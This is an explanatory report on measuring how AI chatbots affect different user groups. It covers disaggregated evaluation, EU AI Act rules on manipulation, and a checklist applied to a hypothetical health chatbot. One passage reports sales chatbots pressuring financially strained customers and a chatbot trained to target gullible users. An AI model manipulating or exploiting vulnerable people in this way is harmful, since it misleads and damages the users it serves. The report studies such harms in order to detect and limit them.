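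The best-known example is the Gender Shades study, which tested three commercial systems that classified a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on people with darker skin overall, so reporting results only by gender and by skin tone separately would have understated the error rate for women with darker skin.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. They regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory, because a confirmatory one must account for everything else that could affect performance, such as the lighting in photographs.

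*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits a regression to estimate performance for small groups defined by several characteristics, instead of analysing each group separately. It reports reliable estimates for some groups with fewer than 25 observations. Influence evaluations need more data than these accuracy estimates because measuring an effect requires results from both treated and untreated group members.

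A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its intended uses and test results. Barocas and colleagues thought model cards might lead developers to publish more of their own results broken down by group. Progress has been partial. Google included results on manipulation in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, but Akbulut and colleagues published the detailed results by subject and country in a later paper.

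### European rules on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques and, separately, the exploitation of vulnerable people. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the second prohibition applies if a system exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* discuss the vulnerability and the distortion of behaviour under separate headings.

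A good average result is therefore no defence, but a regulator would need more than a bad result for one group to prove a violation. If older users do worse with a chatbot, for example, the regulator would also have to show that the system exploited their age and that the harm was significant.

The list of vulnerabilities also has gaps. The sales chatbots that put more pressure on customers short of money come close to the prohibited case, because they used their customers' economic situation. But the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained singled out users whose profiles suggested they were gullible, and the list covers gullibility only when it results from a listed vulnerability.

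Evaluations can't test the legal standard directly. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing significant harm in an experiment would be unethical, so they measured changes in beliefs and low-stakes behaviour instead.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Providers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow this chapter to comply with some of their duties under the EU AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and keep reducing it until it is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write real-world scenarios of how each risk could arise. If a scenario specifies who would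 be affected, the evaluator has a reason to test that group.

### A checklist for evaluators

The following checklist combines published requirements with steps inferred from the evidence on simulators, preference ratings and individual effects.

| Step | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the quantity the decision needs | Using an average when the decision depends on how many people are harmed | Published: choose a main outcome that fits the decision. Inferred: choose between an average, a fraction harmed and a worst-group effect |
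| 2. Publish effects by topic and group, with uncertainty | Missing opposite effects, or mistaking noise for them | Published: CONSORT, AI trial guidelines, disaggregated evaluation |
| 3. Compare any simulator with the item-mean baseline | Crediting a simulator with knowledge of individuals when it only knows the average answers | Inferred from Ahn and colleagues |
| 4. Report the spread of effects and bounds on the fraction harmed | Assuming that a positive average means nobody lost | Published: spread. Inferred from Kallus: bounds |
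| 5. Fix subgroups in advance | Picking out chance differences after seeing the results | Published: AI trial guidelines, CONSORT, ICEMAN |
| 6. Ask some questions twice | Counting ordinary changes of answer as harm or disagreement | Published: check reliability in a pilot. Inferred: repeat questions in the main study too |
| 7. Release individual-level data safely | Preventing others from checking for patterns that the averages hide | Published: CONSORT, AI trial guidelines |

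In a preference evaluation, the second step means publishing win rates by question type and voter group. The sixth means showing each repeated pair of responses to the same voter twice, and the seventh means including an anonymous code for each voter in the data.

An evaluator who relies on a simulator's predicted effects, and not only its answers, should also compare those effects with real ones.

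### The checklist applied to a health chatbot

A hypothetical company plans to release a health chatbot to a million users, a tenth of them aged 70 or over. It recruits 6,000 younger people and 2,000 older ones, and each person answers one question about symptoms, medicines or appointments. Half of each age group then discuss their question with the chatbot while the rest read an unrelated article, and everyone answers again. The company's original rule is to release the chatbot if it raises the share of correct answers by at least 3 percentage points.

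| Users | Correct, control | Correct, chatbot | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 60% | 68% | +8 | +5.6 to +10.4 |
| 70 and over | 62% | 50% | −12 | −16.3 to −7.7 |
| All, weighted to match users | 60.2% | 66.2% | +6 | +3.8 to +8.2 |

Under the original rule, the company would release the chatbot to everyone. Had it filled in the checklist, it would have had more to consider:

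| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Quantity | The average effect and the effect in each age group. No release if either group loses more than 5 points |
| 2. Effects | Older users: −30 on medicines, −3 on each other topic. Younger users: +8 on every topic |
| 3. Simulator | Correctly predicted whether a control participant would be right 58% of the time, against 60% for the baseline, so the company tests real older people |
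| 4. Spread and bounds | Effects by age and topic have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Between 1.2% and 15.4% of users harmed |
| 5. Subgroups | Two age groups and three topics, registered before recruitment |
| 6. Repeated questions | In the control group, 8% went from right to wrong. With the chatbot, 6% of younger and 20% of older users did |
| 7. Data | Both answers, age group, topic and condition for each person, without transcripts |

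Across all chatbot users, weighted by age, 7.4% went from right to wrong on the repeated questions, slightly fewer than in the control group. This total could easily have reassured the company, because the problem appears only when it compares older chatbot users with older people in the control group.

Ignoring sampling error, the lower bound of 1.2% means that the chatbot would cause at least 12,000 of the million users to be wrong when they would otherwise have been right. The company gets this range by calculating the bounds separately by age group and by whether people's first answer was right. Without these separate calculations, the range would be 0% to 34%.

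The whole interval for older users lies below −5, so the company postpones the release. It blocks questions about medicines, which caused most of the loss, and plans a second test of the other two topics. The estimated effect of those two topics on older users is −3 points, with an interval from about −8 to +2, so the company can't conclude from the first study that the remaining loss is acceptable. Narrowing that interval to 2 points on either side of the estimate would take about 4,600 older people in each arm.

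### Cost and false alarms

A second study of more than 9,000 older people would be expensive, and the chatbot might change before the study ended. *Principles and Guidelines* says that some teams will struggle to meet its requirements, but that a reduced version probably wouldn't work because the guidelines depend on one another. For instance, preregistration gives little protection if researchers then leave out some of their outcomes.

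That argument applies more to running large studies than to reporting results. A small team that already has its participants' ages and answers can publish the effects by age group with almost no extra work. The intervals may be very wide, but they will show readers how uncertain the estimate for each group is. Recruiting enough people to rule out harm is expensive, but developers can reserve it for groups and topics where an error would be serious.

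If a chatbot affects everyone equally and researchers run 20 independent tests for subgroup differences at the 0.05 level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing at the 0.005 level lowers that chance to about 10%, but it also makes real differences harder to detect.

It is best to use different standards of evidence for different actions. A developer should need strong evidence before announcing that a chatbot harms or especially benefits some group, but much less before testing that group again. Researchers can limit their confirmatory tests to a few groups and publish the other results as exploratory. A rule that allowed them to publish only statistically significant differences would be worse, because it would hide how many differences they had tested for.

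### Privacy and the choice of groups

The data that would help outsiders check for harm can also identify participants. The 72 combinations of characteristics in the earlier example had about 28 members each, and splitting each group across 12 regions would leave about two of its members in each region. Transcripts are riskier because people mention their illnesses, jobs and families.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers put de-identified data in public repositories. Under CONSORT, they should state where and how others can get access, which leaves room for a controlled archive. For many AI evaluations, a sensible compromise would be to publish answers with broad group labels and let approved researchers analyse the transcripts on a secure system. But removing too much information can prevent researchers from linking conversations by the same user, as in Sharma and colleagues'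 study of Claude.

People also disagree about which groups to test. Article 5 suggests age, disability and social or economic situation, the AI trial guidelines add skill and familiarity with AI, and Gender Shades shows why combinations matter. No study can run confirmatory tests on all of them. A developer that chooses the groups by itself might leave out those likely to have poor results. Barocas and colleagues note that outside evaluators may be more credible but often have fewer resources and less access to the system. Publishing the list of groups before the study, with the reason for each, would at least let critics object while the list can still be changed.

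A group's boundaries can be as arbitrary as the choice of group. The invented company's result might have looked different with a cut-off at 65 instead of 70, and under ICEMAN, the claim would be less credible unless the company had a good reason for choosing 70. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* recommends analysing characteristics such as age on their original scale. The company could plot the chatbot's effect against age to see whether the harm begins suddenly or grows gradually.

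Some critics worry that publishing results by group will encourage stereotypes or help someone target the people who are easiest to influence. Targeting is a real risk in persuasion studies and a reason to restrict access to detailed predictions about individuals, but hiding a group's average loss would mainly protect the developer.

### The average or the worst-off group

Even with perfect data, the company would have to decide whose results matter most. If each of the million users asks one question and a third of the questions are about medicines, blocking that topic spares about 10,000 older users from a wrong answer. But about 24,000 younger users then get a question wrong that the chatbot would have helped them get right, so blocking the topic reduces the total number of correct answers.

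Someone who defends using the average would say that the 24,000 matter as much as the 10,000, and that an error about medicines is equally dangerous at any age. A rule that always protects the worst-off group can also impose large losses on everyone else to prevent a small loss to that group, as worst-group training methods can.

However, the younger users' loss would leave them no worse off than before the chatbot existed, while the older users would be worse off because the company released it. Many people think a company has a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to provide a benefit, which is why curing some patients with a drug does not excuse poisoning others who didn't need it. The older users also gain nothing from the younger users' correct answers.

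The argument for relying on the average is stronger when the same people receive the gains and the losses over time, or when users know the risks and can easily choose something else. Neither condition holds here, because the loss falls on one group whose members probably can't tell that the chatbot is misleading them. This is a strong reason to protect them, but the company doesn't have to block the topic for everyone. It could send older users' questions about medicines to a pharmacist and keep the chatbot's answers for younger users, if it can establish users' ages reliably without collecting more personal data than it needs.
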